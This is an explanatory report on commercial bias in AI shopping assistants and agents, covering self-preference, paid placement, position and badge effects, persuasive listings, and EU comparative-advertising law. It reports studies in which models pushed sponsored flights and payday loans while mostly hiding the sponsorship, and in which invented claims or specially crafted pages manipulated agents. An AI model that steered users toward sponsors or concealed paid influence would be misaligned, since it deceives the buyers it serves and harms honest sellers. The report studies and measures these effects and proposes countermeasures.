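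In the test closest to product comparison, coding agents picked the best of four answers to each question. The same model had written all four, but the labels in the file attributed them at random to two Anthropic and two OpenAI models. Both agents favoured answers labelled as coming from the more capable models. On general questions, Claude Code also preferred answers labelled Claude Opus 3 to those labelled GPT-4o, and Codex did the reverse. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code chose the answer labelled Opus 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time, while Codex treated them equally. Neither agent told the user in any of the recorded runs that the labels had influenced its choice.

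One model had written every answer, so a preference for a particular writing style cannot explain this bias. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) study that separate effect in recruitment in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*. Because of it, a model might favour an advertisement it wrote for someone else's product, or undervalue its own maker's product because a person wrote the description. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines data on choices between texts and finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own output over other models'.

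Some preference for the maker depends on what the model has been told about itself. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, GPT-4o had to match positive and negative words with the names of AI models. It overwhelmingly gave GPT the positive words in the consumer app, but when accessed through the API, it split them almost evenly between GPT and its rivals. Adding one line that told the model it was ChatGPT restored the preference.

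The same line affected judgments about products. GPT-4o scored proposals for security software out of seven, and the proposals differed only in which AI model powered the product. When told it was ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave the GPT version 5.74 and the Gemini version 5.62. When told it was Gemini, it gave them 5.60 and 5.88. An instruction to be neutral barely reduced the effect. The differences are small, but they could decide a sale when a procurement agent must buy only one product.

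The preference even extended to Ramp AI, a company the researchers invented as the maker of a fictional model. The models cannot have learned anything about the company's merits. A developer may write "You are ChatGPT" in a system prompt only so that the assistant introduces itself correctly, but the line can also bias the assistant's comparisons.

### Amazon's own brand in search results

The same concern arose with ordinary marketplaces years before chatbots. *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) examines whether Amazon's search gives more visibility to its own brand, Amazon Basics, than to similar products that other sellers offer under their own labels. It first lists the attributes that may legitimately influence a recommendation, then checks whether ownership still makes a difference after accounting for them. Two studies in the paper found almost no evidence that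 ownership made a difference.

That result does not rule out favouritism elsewhere on Amazon, since Reimers and Waldfogel found signs of it towards Amazon's own titles among discounted ebooks. The result also depends on the list of legitimate attributes. If the list includes a feature that mostly Amazon's products have, such as a particular delivery service, the method can wrongly attribute favouritism to that feature. The two studies also exclude personalised results. The researchers suggest studying these with a browser plugin that records what individual shoppers see, as Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay have done.

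An assistant is harder to study this way because its short answers don't show which products it rejected. Alexa for Shopping could treat Amazon Basics differently than Amazon's search engine does, so finding no bias in one is little evidence that the other is unbiased.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A conclusive experiment would combine methods that researchers have so far used separately. It would present identical offers under several developers' names to each developer's models and to unaffiliated ones. If Google's model picked the Google offer in 45% of trials and the unaffiliated models picked it in 35%, quality could not explain the ten-point difference, because the offers are the same. Google's general fame would also be an unlikely explanation, because it should influence the unaffiliated models too.

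The researchers would then change what the system prompt says about the model's maker. If the ten points disappear when Google's model is given a different identity, the stated identity caused them. If they remain, the model probably learned the preference in training. Running the same comparison in the consumer app, with the developer's product feeds and integrations on and then off, would measure how much those connections add.

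The experiment would also need open questions that supply no offers, because well-known brands gain most from being mentioned in the first place, and a developer's own products may too. For these questions, the researchers would have to measure the products' merit separately, because real products differ.

Outsiders can already run most of these tests, but only the developer can switch off its own integrations. Tests of the finished model cannot show whether a preference from training was deliberate, because a planned bias and an accidental one can produce the same answers. Answering that question would require the developer's training records. The developer could also train two versions of a model, one with its own product documentation and one without, and compare what they recommend.

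## Payment for placement: advertising, commissions and data deals

A developer can profit from a recommendation without selling any products of its own, because sellers will pay for a good place in the answer. They can pay through ads, paid mentions or commissions. The developer's data deals also affect which sellers the system finds.

### How money reaches a recommendation

The most visible form of paid placement is an ad shown separately from the assistant's reply. For example, a headphone maker pays to appear in a labelled box below the reply, and the reply is supposed to stay the same. Sponsored content appears inside the reply, for example when the developer instructs the model to mention certain sellers. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that models instructed to include ads in their answers scored only about 2% lower on some benchmarks. A developer could therefore add sponsored content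 without making the assistant noticeably worse at other tasks.

Payment can also change how often an assistant recommends a brand without adding anything that looks like an ad. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) calls this probability placement. If a headphone maker paid to appear in 25% of answers instead of 20%, no answer would contain a sponsored passage to label.

A commission gives the developer an interest in which product the user chooses and in whether they buy at all. That interest can affect which questions an assistant asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this possibility in a simulation, without real shoppers. Suppose the headphones that pay commission are unusually light. The assistant asks whether weight matters, the commuter truthfully says yes, and the assistant never asks about noise. The ranking step will then pick the light pair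 even if it has no information about the commission.

In a licensing deal, the developer usually pays a publisher. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note, for instance, that OpenAI's partnership with Axel Springer makes articles from Politico and Business Insider available to ChatGPT. No headphone maker has paid for this, but those whose products these publications review may gain exposure.

Some review sites also earn commission through affiliate links, which record that a buyer came from the site. An assistant that relies on their reviews can repeat a bias that a seller paid the site for. *Position* (2026), a paper on the risks of generative engine optimisation, proposes labelling answers that cite sources with affiliate links or code that marks a link as sponsored. It also warns against labelling too much, since a review with affiliate links may be accurate.

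### What the developers do and promise

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By mid-August it had launched them in eight more countries, including Britain and Japan. It then announced ads in 31 European markets in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). These were due to start on 24 August, according to Digiday's *OpenAI’s ads business hits Europe at the six month mark*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports a total of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers by 21 October. Only users of the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan see the ads.

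Before the test, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles. One of them, "answer independence", is that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which OpenAI optimises for what is most helpful to the user. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* adds that ads run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape or rank its replies. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the ads on a user's screen, but the user can share one with it by selecting "Ask ChatGPT". Ads do not appear near conversations about health or politics. Users of the Free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages and features.

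OpenAI's method for choosing ads in ChatGPT has become more commercial. In February, OpenAI promised in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) to show the most relevant ad first. It now also considers how much each advertiser bids. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) describes the system as a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In a simple second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay per click or have the system aim for outcomes such as purchases, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI may also use past chats to choose ads if the user allows it, though it did not at first offer this in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

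Kitson (2026), in *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, reports a preliminary American study by the marketing firm SE Ranking, which ran 50,000 prompts and found ads on 25% to 30% of commercial queries in both ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. By the end of August, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, but advertisers may be getting a poor return. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads*, calculates that a click would have to cost about $0.26 to match the return on Google's ads. The one advertiser whose price is known paid $1.72. If advertisers demand a better return, OpenAI will have to charge less or make its ads more effective, and favourable mentions of advertisers in ChatGPT's answers would probably be very effective. OpenAI says its principles will not change, but it plans "more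 native" ways for businesses to reach users in ChatGPT.

Google separates ads from answers less strictly. Its search and shopping ads can appear above, below and, in some markets, within AI Overviews. Google ranks these ads with its usual auction systems. Microsoft also shows ads in its Copilot assistant, separately from the response. In February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude would stay free of ads and paid product placements. A promise to carry no ads does not by itself rule out commissions or licensing deals.

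### What independence would have to mean

To test a promise that ads do not influence answers, an auditor needs a definition that evidence could contradict. One such definition is that the probability of each possible answer stays the same whatever the advertisers do:

P(answer | question, user, advertising) = P(answer | question, user)

Here "advertising" covers who buys ads, what they bid and which ads appear. The definition uses probabilities because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the advertising stays the same, so a single changed answer doesn't prove that advertising affected it.

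A match between an ad and an answer does not prove that advertising influenced the answer. OpenAI's ad system uses the current conversation, which can include ChatGPT's own replies when personalisation is on. If ChatGPT recommends Sony headphones and a Sony ad appears below the answer, the system may have selected the ad because of the recommendation.

The auditor therefore has to change the advertising and keep everything else the same. A headphone maker could do this with OpenAI's geographic targeting, by running its campaign in randomly chosen regions and comparing how often unpaid answers name its brand in regions with and without the campaign. If the brand normally appears in 20% of answers, the company would need about 6,500 independent answers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 22%. No test can prove that the effect is exactly zero, so the developer would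 also have to commit to keeping it within a margin, such as one percentage point.

This experiment would miss any change that affects all sellers alike. Franck and Peitz point out that a platform can make paid prominence more valuable by weakening the unpaid alternatives. If ChatGPT named fewer small brands in its answers, more of them would need to buy ads, but no brand's place in the answers would depend on whether it advertised. Ruling this out requires a second condition, that the developer does not consider advertising revenue when deciding how to train, instruct or adjust the model. Outsiders could check that only with internal records, such as the figures managers saw before approving a change. Both conditions would also have to cover commissions and partnerships, because a developer could keep a promise about ads and still let other payments influence the model's answers.

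### Models that have a sponsor

Models often favour a sponsor when their instructions suggest it. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as booking assistants for a company that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged but did not require the models to prioritise these airlines. Each model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at roughly half the price. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of cases, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

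The models that resisted the sponsor did not necessarily disclose the sponsorship more often. Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose it 98% of the time, and GPT-5.1 89% of the time. When a user asked to book with a particular airline that was not a sponsor, every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 always did.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of cases on average, and the OpenAI models in 53%. These rates depend on which AI model classified the answers. The 47% comes from GPT-4o, which Wu and colleagues also used, but classifying the same answers with two other models gave 65% and 71%. The classifiers agreed even less on whether an answer had concealed the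 sponsorship, so the disclosure figures in both studies are less certain than the recommendation rates.

The size of the commission made almost no difference. When Maier and colleagues raised it from 1% to 20% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate of sponsored recommendations changed by at most seven percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. Wu and colleagues found that models recommended the expensive flight to privileged users 64% of the time, compared with 49% for disadvantaged users. The models seem to have followed the suggestion whenever they judged that the user could afford the sponsored option, without considering what the company would earn. A developer that wanted to exploit high commissions would have to weigh those earnings itself and write the result into its instructions to the model.

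Poorer users got no such protection when the sponsor was a payday lender, which makes small, expensive short-term loans. Both OpenAI models promoted such loans to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 96% of theirs. Maier and colleagues counted promotions by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan". This method can also count warnings as promotions, though the researchers found few warnings in a sample of 30 answers. GPT-5.1, a newer model, recommended the lender 71% of the time in the original study.

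Users can counter some of this steering. Maier and colleagues added a short request to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell from 47% to 1% in the open-weight models and from 53% to zero in OpenAI's. The paper's title credits the table, but the instruction to pick the cheapest flight may explain most of the drop, since the sponsored flight was always the expensive one. A request that gave that rule without a table cut the rate to 2.4% in the open-weight models. Neither request would help a user who cares mainly about something other than price. An instruction from the company to serve only the customer had a much smaller effect, reducing GPT-4o's rate from 45% to 26%.

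An ad can affect a model's answers even when nobody has instructed the model to favour the advertised product. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports an experiment at Mount Sinai, a New York medical school, with 12 models and 33 clinical cases written by doctors. The researchers gave each model the case either alone or right after a real, clearly labelled drug ad. The ad raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. In four cases, the share rose from zero to 100%. In a subset of free-text answers, only 29.9% mentioned the ad.

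The shift was often between appropriate treatments, and the ads did not clearly increase recommendations of poor ones. Patients might therefore be unharmed, but the makers of the other drugs would lose sales for no medical reason. The result supports OpenAI's decision to keep ads out of the model's input. That separation does not cover ads on web pages that an assistant retrieves, and these might have a similar effect if their text reaches the model.

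### Whether people notice

Steering a model matters commercially only if people follow its advice. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular ebook readers to choose a book to keep from a real catalogue. Some used an ordinary search page and others used a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

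| How the sponsored books appeared | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| High in search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

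Position alone had little effect in either interface. Most of the increase came from what the chatbot wrote about the books, and all five models were similarly persuasive. The accuracy column gives the share of the books readers named as promoted that really were promoted. Readers who noticed no bias scored zero. Only 22.3% of readers noticed bias when the chatbot tried to persuade them, and only 14.6% did when it also hid its intent.

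The sponsored share was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and the "Sponsored" labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. The margin of error includes a drop of about 12 points, so labels may help somewhat, but most readers still chose a sponsored book. Readers who have just seen three sentences on why a novel suits them may not care that its publisher paid for those sentences.

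Readers did not seem to value the sponsored books any less. Each reader could trade the chosen book for a dollar. In each condition, between 30% and 39% kept the book, and the differences were not significant. After the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five points in the three persuasion conditions. But sponsorship was random and the books were free, so the sponsored ones were no worse on average and cost the reader nothing extra. A real sponsor may pay because its product is worse or more expensive.

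### When a commission biases the advice

These figures can be used to estimate when steering would be profitable. Suppose an assistant earns a €12 commission on each sale of a €120 pair of headphones, and its users behave like the readers in the experiment. Out of 100 users, 20 would buy that pair by chance and about 61 would buy it after persuasion, so persuasion brings in an extra €494 in commission. About 22 users notice the bias. If they all leave for another assistant, persuasion is still profitable as long as each would have earned the developer less than about €22 in future.

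Hiding the intent lowers that limit to €17, because it halves the extra sales but reduces the number of users who notice by only a third. With labels, the extra commission is still €426, but at least 35 users notice the promotion. If they left too, the limit would drop to €12 or less. Labels could therefore discourage steering even though they barely change what people buy, but only if users object to promotion that the developer has disclosed.

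A percentage commission gives the developer a reason to recommend more expensive products, even if every seller pays the same rate. At 10%, the developer earns €14 on a €140 pair of headphones and €9.50 on a €95 pair. A flat fee per sale removes that reason, but the developer still earns nothing if the assistant tells the commuter that their old headphones are good enough.

Competition between sellers can cancel the bias, because steering depends on the difference between commissions. If a rival also pays €12, the developer earns the same from either pair and loses nothing by recommending the better one. Buyers may still pay for the commissions through higher prices, and a new company that cannot afford €12 is at a disadvantage. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) shows that commissions can also help by directing buyers towards products that are cheaper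 to make, because sellers with lower costs can afford to pay more. Capping commissions or requiring advisers to disclose them can therefore sometimes make the market less efficient.

Competition between assistants instead increases how much a developer loses when users stop trusting its assistant. If users can easily switch, those who notice steering are more likely to leave. In the example, a developer that lost €30 from each user who noticed would lose money overall by persuading. Competition protects buyers only from bias that enough of them can detect, and more than three quarters of the readers did not notice even open persuasion.

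Sellers also change their offers once they know whom the adviser favours. *A Model of Biased Intermediation* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2019) shows that the effect on buyers depends on whether their interests conflict with those of sellers. They conflict when sellers compete on price, since a lower price helps the buyer but reduces the seller's margin. The favoured seller then offers a worse deal, and the bias harms buyers. Headphone makers, for example, compete heavily on price, so an assistant that favoured the pair with the commission would probably also make that pair more expensive. Buyers' and sellers' interests can also coincide, perhaps for a subscription app that keeps customers longer when it works better. The favoured seller then has a reason to offer a better deal than its rival, and buyers can end up better off than with unbiased advice.

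## Position, badges and persuasive wording

A seller can rise in an AI shopping agent's ranking without paying the agent's developer. The agent reads a page on which the marketplace sets the order of products and awards badges, and sellers write the descriptions. The order, badges and descriptions can all change what the agent buys, even if the products stay the same.

### Where an offer stands on the page

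Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They took the listings from eight Amazon categories, such as toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. An agent saw a screenshot and had to buy one item for a shopper who stated no preferences. For each category the researchers generated 500 pages, shuffling the positions, varying the prices, ratings and review counts, and assigning badges at random. A product's appeal therefore can't explain why it sold better in one position than in another.

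All three models favoured the top row, but they differed in which columns they favoured. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right-hand side. If all eight products were identical, Claude would choose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time. Moving it to the middle of the top row would make Claude about five times as likely to buy it. Order still mattered when the agents received the products as a plain ranked list of data, so page layout doesn't fully explain the effect. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

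A new version of a model can favour a different position. When the researchers replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top, and sales shifted between products although the listings had not changed. Columbia Business School, where two of the researchers work, compares such an upgrade to a demand shock for sellers. A later poster with the same title, by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, covers GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, and also reports position effects that differ between models.

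Estimates of what a good position is worth vary widely. Allouah and colleagues calculate that moving up to the top row would offset roughly a doubling of the price for Claude and GPT-4.1, but an increase of only 17% for Gemini. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, showed agents two closely matched products, such as two pairs of headphones, and raised the price of one until the agents chose it only half the time. Being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price to models that react strongly to price, and 14% to GPT-4o mini.

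The set-ups probably explain much of the gap. When two pairs of headphones differ only in price, the price is hard to overlook. Eight different products also vary in ratings, reviews and brand names, so price stands out less and position can affect the choice more. Most real shopping is more like the second case.

Agents also depend less on position when they reason for longer. Wadi and Ma (2026) compared five models with data on real shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents inspected more listings than people did and avoided low-ranked ones less, though they tended to skip the middle of the list. Position affected their final choice mainly at low reasoning effort. Longer reasoning costs the developer more, and if free-plan users get less of it, their advice may depend more on the order of the listings.

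### Badges

Allouah and colleagues estimated the effect of each badge with a conditional logit model, a standard way of inferring preferences from choices. Each feature of a listing has an effect, and

new odds of purchase = old odds × e^effect

For Claude, the effect of an "Overall Pick" badge was 1.06, which multiplies the odds that it buys the product by 2.9. If Claude would otherwise buy a product 10% of the time (odds of 1 to 9), the badge raises that to 24.3%. The table shows the badge's effect on such a product for each model.

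| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

In the mock shop, the badge was assigned at random and meant nothing, but for Gemini it offset a price more than twice as high. On a real marketplace, a badge may reflect good reviews and few returns, so an agent has some reason to trust it. But the agent usually can't check how the marketplace awards the badge, and a marketplace that sells its own products could use it to steer agents that other companies built.

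The penalty for sponsored products suggests that agents discount advertising. Advertising can still work, because a sponsor usually pays for a better position as well. On the scale of the logit model, the sponsored tag cancelled about a tenth of the gain from moving up a row for Claude, a quarter for GPT-4.1 and three quarters for Gemini. The penalty gives marketplaces that depend on advertising revenue a reason to make the tag harder for agents to read.

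A notice that only a few items remained had no clear effect on Claude or GPT-4.1, and it made Gemini less likely to buy.

### Claims that look like evidence

Buecheler and colleagues measured the effect of single sentences in the same way as the effect of position. They added a sentence to one of the two products and raised that product's price until the agent was indifferent on average. With GPT-4o, "Recommended by audio experts" offset a price increase of 19.8%, or about €24 on a €120 pair of headphones. A claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen the best-selling model offset an increase of 12.9%, but a claim of over 1,000 customers offset only 1.3%.

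Some persuasive wording had little or no effect on GPT-4o. The same sentence about audio experts added only 1.9% to what it would pay for a coffee machine, and restating a percentage as a fraction made no difference. But it would pay 22.3% more for headphones described as a pair that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" than for a pair described as returned by one in ten buyers, although the two descriptions are equivalent.

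The apparent strength of a notice that only a few items were left depends on how it is measured. GPT-4o chose the product with the notice in 95% of trials at equal prices, but dropped it once it cost 1.6% more. The price measure also has a weakness, because it depends partly on how strongly a model reacts to price. The expert endorsement was worth a price difference of just 1.6% to Claude Sonnet, although every model in the main comparison chose the endorsed headphones at least 75% of the time when prices were equal.

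Persuasive wording can also lead an AI system to choose an unknown brand over a famous one. In the skincare experiments by Chu and Hou, an invented brand beat a well-known one with identical specifications only about 4% of the time. When the invented brand's description included made-up claims of clinical evidence and the famous brand's stayed neutral, the invented brand won 73% of the time. Its success rate was 99% on Gemini 3 Flash, 69% on GPT-4o mini and 55% on Claude Sonnet. Customer testimonials worked almost as well on Gemini and GPT, but with them the invented brand won only 7% of the time on Claude. With ordinary sales pressure, such as limited stock, it won 10% to 13% of the time overall.

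As the clinical claims became more aggressive, GPT recommended the invented brand more often, reaching 93%, while Claude's rate rose to 55% at the moderate level and fell to 9% at the most aggressive. Three levels of intensity are too few to establish a pattern. Combining clinical claims with testimonials also reduced Claude's recommendations, which Chu and Hou suggest was because the combination seemed too good to be true.

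On average, the made-up evidence had the same effect as 0.17 extra stars or a 15% discount. The models reasonably cared about clinical evidence, since a genuine trial ought to help a face cream, but they were wrong to accept it unchecked. The experiment gave them only the descriptions, but an agent with web search could at least look for the trial.

### When a claim leads to a worse purchase

In most of the experiments so far, the agent chose between equally good products, so persuading it did the buyer little harm. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, tested whether a cue can make an agent reject the best product. In each of 200 shopping tasks, one product met every requirement in the user's request and the others missed one, such as the preferred brand. The researchers then added a cue to an inferior product. The table shows how often each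 model chose the right product before and after the cue was added.

| Cue on the inferior product | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim of large sales (bandwagon) | 86.5% → 62.5% | 84.0% → 55.5% | 86.0% → 66.5% | 89.5% → 71.0% |
| False link to a prestigious brand (authority) | 86.5% → 76.5% | 93.5% → 84.5% | 86.0% → 77.5% | 89.5% → 84.0% |
| Flash sale or low stock (marketing) | 86.5% → 84.0% | 72.0% → 72.5% | 86.0% → 68.0% | 89.5% → 90.0% |
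| First or last place in the list (position) | 86.5% → 87.5% | 92.0% → 94.0% | 86.0% → 83.0% | 89.5% → 89.5% |

Claims of high sales lowered every model's accuracy more than any other cue did. Position barely lowered it, perhaps because the agents had explicit requirements to check, unlike the agents in the mock shop. The marketing cues misled only GPT-4o. Some of them advertised a large discount, which the model may have mistaken for a lower price. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro are less reliable than the rest. Its accuracy before any cue was added ranges from 72% to 93.5%. The paper also reports that sales claims lowered its accuracy by 24.5 points, but the accuracies with and without those claims differ by 28.5.

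A false endorsement misleads an agent more often when the options are close in quality. In a parallel test on job applicants, it cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 85% to 73.5% when the best applicant met one more criterion than the rivals. With a lead of two criteria, accuracy stayed at about 99%. A persuaded agent will therefore buy the second-best headphones more often than a terrible pair. That limits the harm to the buyer but does little to protect the seller of the best pair, since many competing products are nearly as good as each other.

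Agents can also miss the better offer when nobody is trying to persuade them. Allouah and colleagues gave agents products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper or better rated. GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest product in about 9% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 missed the one rated 0.1 stars higher in 29%. According to Columbia Business School, some models treated such differences as insignificant or as display errors. Guo and colleagues' model of delegation assumes an agent that makes no such mistakes.

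### Generative engine optimisation

Sellers have an incentive to exploit these effects by rewriting their pages for AI systems. According to Chu and Hou, an early study of this practice by Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) raised the visibility of pages in AI-generated answers by up to 40%. Greater visibility doesn't guarantee a recommendation, since an answer can cite a maker's page and still advise against its product. Buecheler and colleagues describe a later experiment on products, in which Nestaas and colleagues (2025) used specially written pages to make working search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors'.

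Truthful rewriting has had mixed results. Monaco and colleagues found no significant gain from rewriting pages without changing the facts. Buecheler and colleagues compared 12 truthful versions of one description and found that the price increase GPT-4o would accept ranged from 2.3% to 8.0%. The wording made a difference, but a much smaller one than whether the claim was weak or strong.

Allouah and colleagues had an AI system rewrite one product's description in each of eight categories, with instructions not to invent features. Across three models, sales changed significantly in only six of the 24 cases, all of them large gains. With a rewritten description, a mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 21.8 percentage points, and an iPhone cover's share of Gemini's purchases rose by 23.6 points. The average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 points, depending on the model.

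The results may have been better partly because the rewriting system received the product's list of features and each competitor's sales along with the old description. It could therefore add true facts that the original had left out and choose the ones likely to appeal. A seller that has already published its product's best features may gain little from polishing the prose.

The same experiment is evidence that agents sometimes prefer descriptions written by AI, but it can't show that AI authorship was the reason. Sellers wrote the old descriptions for people, while an AI system wrote the new ones to persuade a particular agent. A fairer comparison would give a human copywriter the same features, sales figures and goal. If models do favour AI-written prose in itself, that would disadvantage sellers who write their own listings, such as a craftsman with no marketing budget.

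### Why sellers face an arms race

Chu and Hou also tested what happens when several sellers adopt the same tactic. One famous skincare brand competed against nine invented ones with identical specifications. A growing number of the invented brands used the made-up clinical claims, while the famous brand kept its neutral description.

| Invented brands making the claims | Recommendations for the famous brand | Recommendations for each brand making the claims |
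|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | none made them |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% |
| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% |

The first brand to make the claims takes most of the market. As others copy it, the claims no longer distinguish any brand, and the models go back to recommending the familiar one. Yet no brand gains by dropping the claims, because the invented brands without them received no recommendations in 1,414 trials.

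Chu and Hou liken this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The comparison is only partly right. The invented brands received nothing when nobody made the claims either, so a brand that abstained lost nothing it had before. When they all made the claims, they ended up very slightly better off, before the cost of writing the copy. The famous brand had the most to lose, and the experiment didn't let it respond.

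A real market would probably come closer to a true dilemma, because small brands there make some sales on merit. Suppose the two-year-old headphone company has paid a laboratory to measure its noise reduction. The result helps it while few sellers cite laboratory tests. Once every competitor cites one, real or invented, an agent that can't tell the real results from the invented ones will ignore them all, and the company's test will no longer win any sales. The buyer also loses useful information. The next company may then decide not to pay for a test.

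Punishing obvious manipulation would not end this race, because each claim can look like ordinary marketing. Chu and Hou propose that platforms check claims of authority, reserve some visibility for products that sellers have not optimised, and require sellers to disclose optimisation. Checking claims addresses the cause most directly, because sellers would then gain more from a real test than from an invented one. Disclosure would provide little information once every seller optimises.

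### Partiality or incompetence

An agent that treats a made-up clinical trial as real seems incompetent rather than partial. Its developer earns nothing from the mistake, and any seller could have written the claim, so the agent still meets the standard of independence. GPT-4o's preference for headphones that nine in ten buyers keep over headphones that one in ten buyers return is just a reasoning error, because the two return rates are the same.

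For sellers, though, it matters whether an agent's errors favor some of them over others. If an agent misread one listing in ten at random, buyers would lose something, but over thousands of purchases no seller would suffer much more than another. An agent that trusts every endorsement moves sales from sellers who make no such claims to those who do, and the sellers most willing to lie gain the most. Equal treatment requires that only merit affect the ranking, so by that standard the agent is partial, whatever causes its error.

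Position and badges again raise doubts about an agent's independence. If agents prefer the top row and a marketplace sells places in it, sellers can pay to be chosen even though the agent's developer receives no money. The developer may not have intended this, but incompetence is a weaker excuse once the developer has measured the preference and left it in place.

An agent can be impartial and still respond to some cues. Buecheler and colleagues distinguish sentences that carry information from those that only rephrase it. The order of a list and the wording of an identical fact should not affect the agent's choice. A claim that 10,000 people bought a certain headphone model may deserve a little weight if it is true, and its effect should depend on whether the agent can confirm it.

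A developer can offset a preference for the first place by running the comparison in several orders and combining the results. The developer could also put every description into a standard table of facts before comparing them, which would remove differences in wording but not false claims. When Tang and colleagues warned GPT-4o to watch for misleading cues and judge quality instead, claims of large sales reduced its accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, down from 19.5 without the warning.

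Training a model to reason does not necessarily protect it from persuasive wording. Tang and colleagues compared two small models, one trained by its developer to reason, and found that claims of large sales reduced both to 66.5% accuracy. Targeted training showed more promise in their test on job applicants. After training on 50 examples of how to see through such cues, both models became eight percentage points more accurate when an inferior applicant had a false endorsement. Tang and colleagues warn that the same method could instead teach a model to favour chosen cues.

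## Consumer law on comparative claims and undisclosed paid ranking

Consumer law usually offers a remedy when a salesperson lies about a phone or hides that its maker pays them to recommend it. An AI intermediary can mislead buyers in the same ways, by repeating a seller's invented evidence or by ranking a sponsor's product first without disclosing the payment.

Suppose an assistant tells a user, "X is the best phone under €500." The assistant's developer may have no financial interest in X, may make X itself, or may take money from X's maker. The legal result depends more on that relationship than on the wording. Most of the relevant rules predate chatbots, so how they apply to generated text is often unsettled.

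### Whether a recommendation counts as advertising

The EU's strictest rules on comparisons apply only to advertising. *Directive 2006/114/EC* (2006) defines advertising as a representation in any form, made in connection with a trade or business, to promote the supply of goods or services. Advertising is comparative if it identifies a competitor or a competitor's products, openly or by implication.

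If Google's assistant called a Google phone the best under €500, a court could well treat the answer as advertising, since Google would be promoting its own product. The answer may identify competitors even though it names none. In 2007, in a dispute between a Belgian brewer and the champagne industry, the European Court of Justice ruled that a reference to a type of product can identify competitors if the audience can tell which companies the advertiser means. An answer that ranked the phone above a named Samsung model would clearly identify a competitor.

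Google would then have to meet all the directive's conditions. The comparison must cover products that meet the same need, must not mislead, and must not denigrate a competitor or take unfair advantage of its reputation. It must also objectively compare at least one feature that is material, relevant, verifiable and representative. "X is the best phone under €500" may fail this last condition because it names no feature. "X ran for 19 hours in our battery test, longer than the nine other phones we tried" could meet it.

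A comparison can still be fairly general. In *Lidl Belgium GmbH & Co KG v Etablissementen Franz Colruyt NV* (2006), the European Court of Justice allowed supermarkets to compare their general price levels, which may help shoppers more than comparing the price of a single product. The advertiser did not have to list every product and price in the advertisement, but had to tell people where and how to check the comparison. An assistant could do this by linking its answer to a list of the phones it considered, with their prices and test results.

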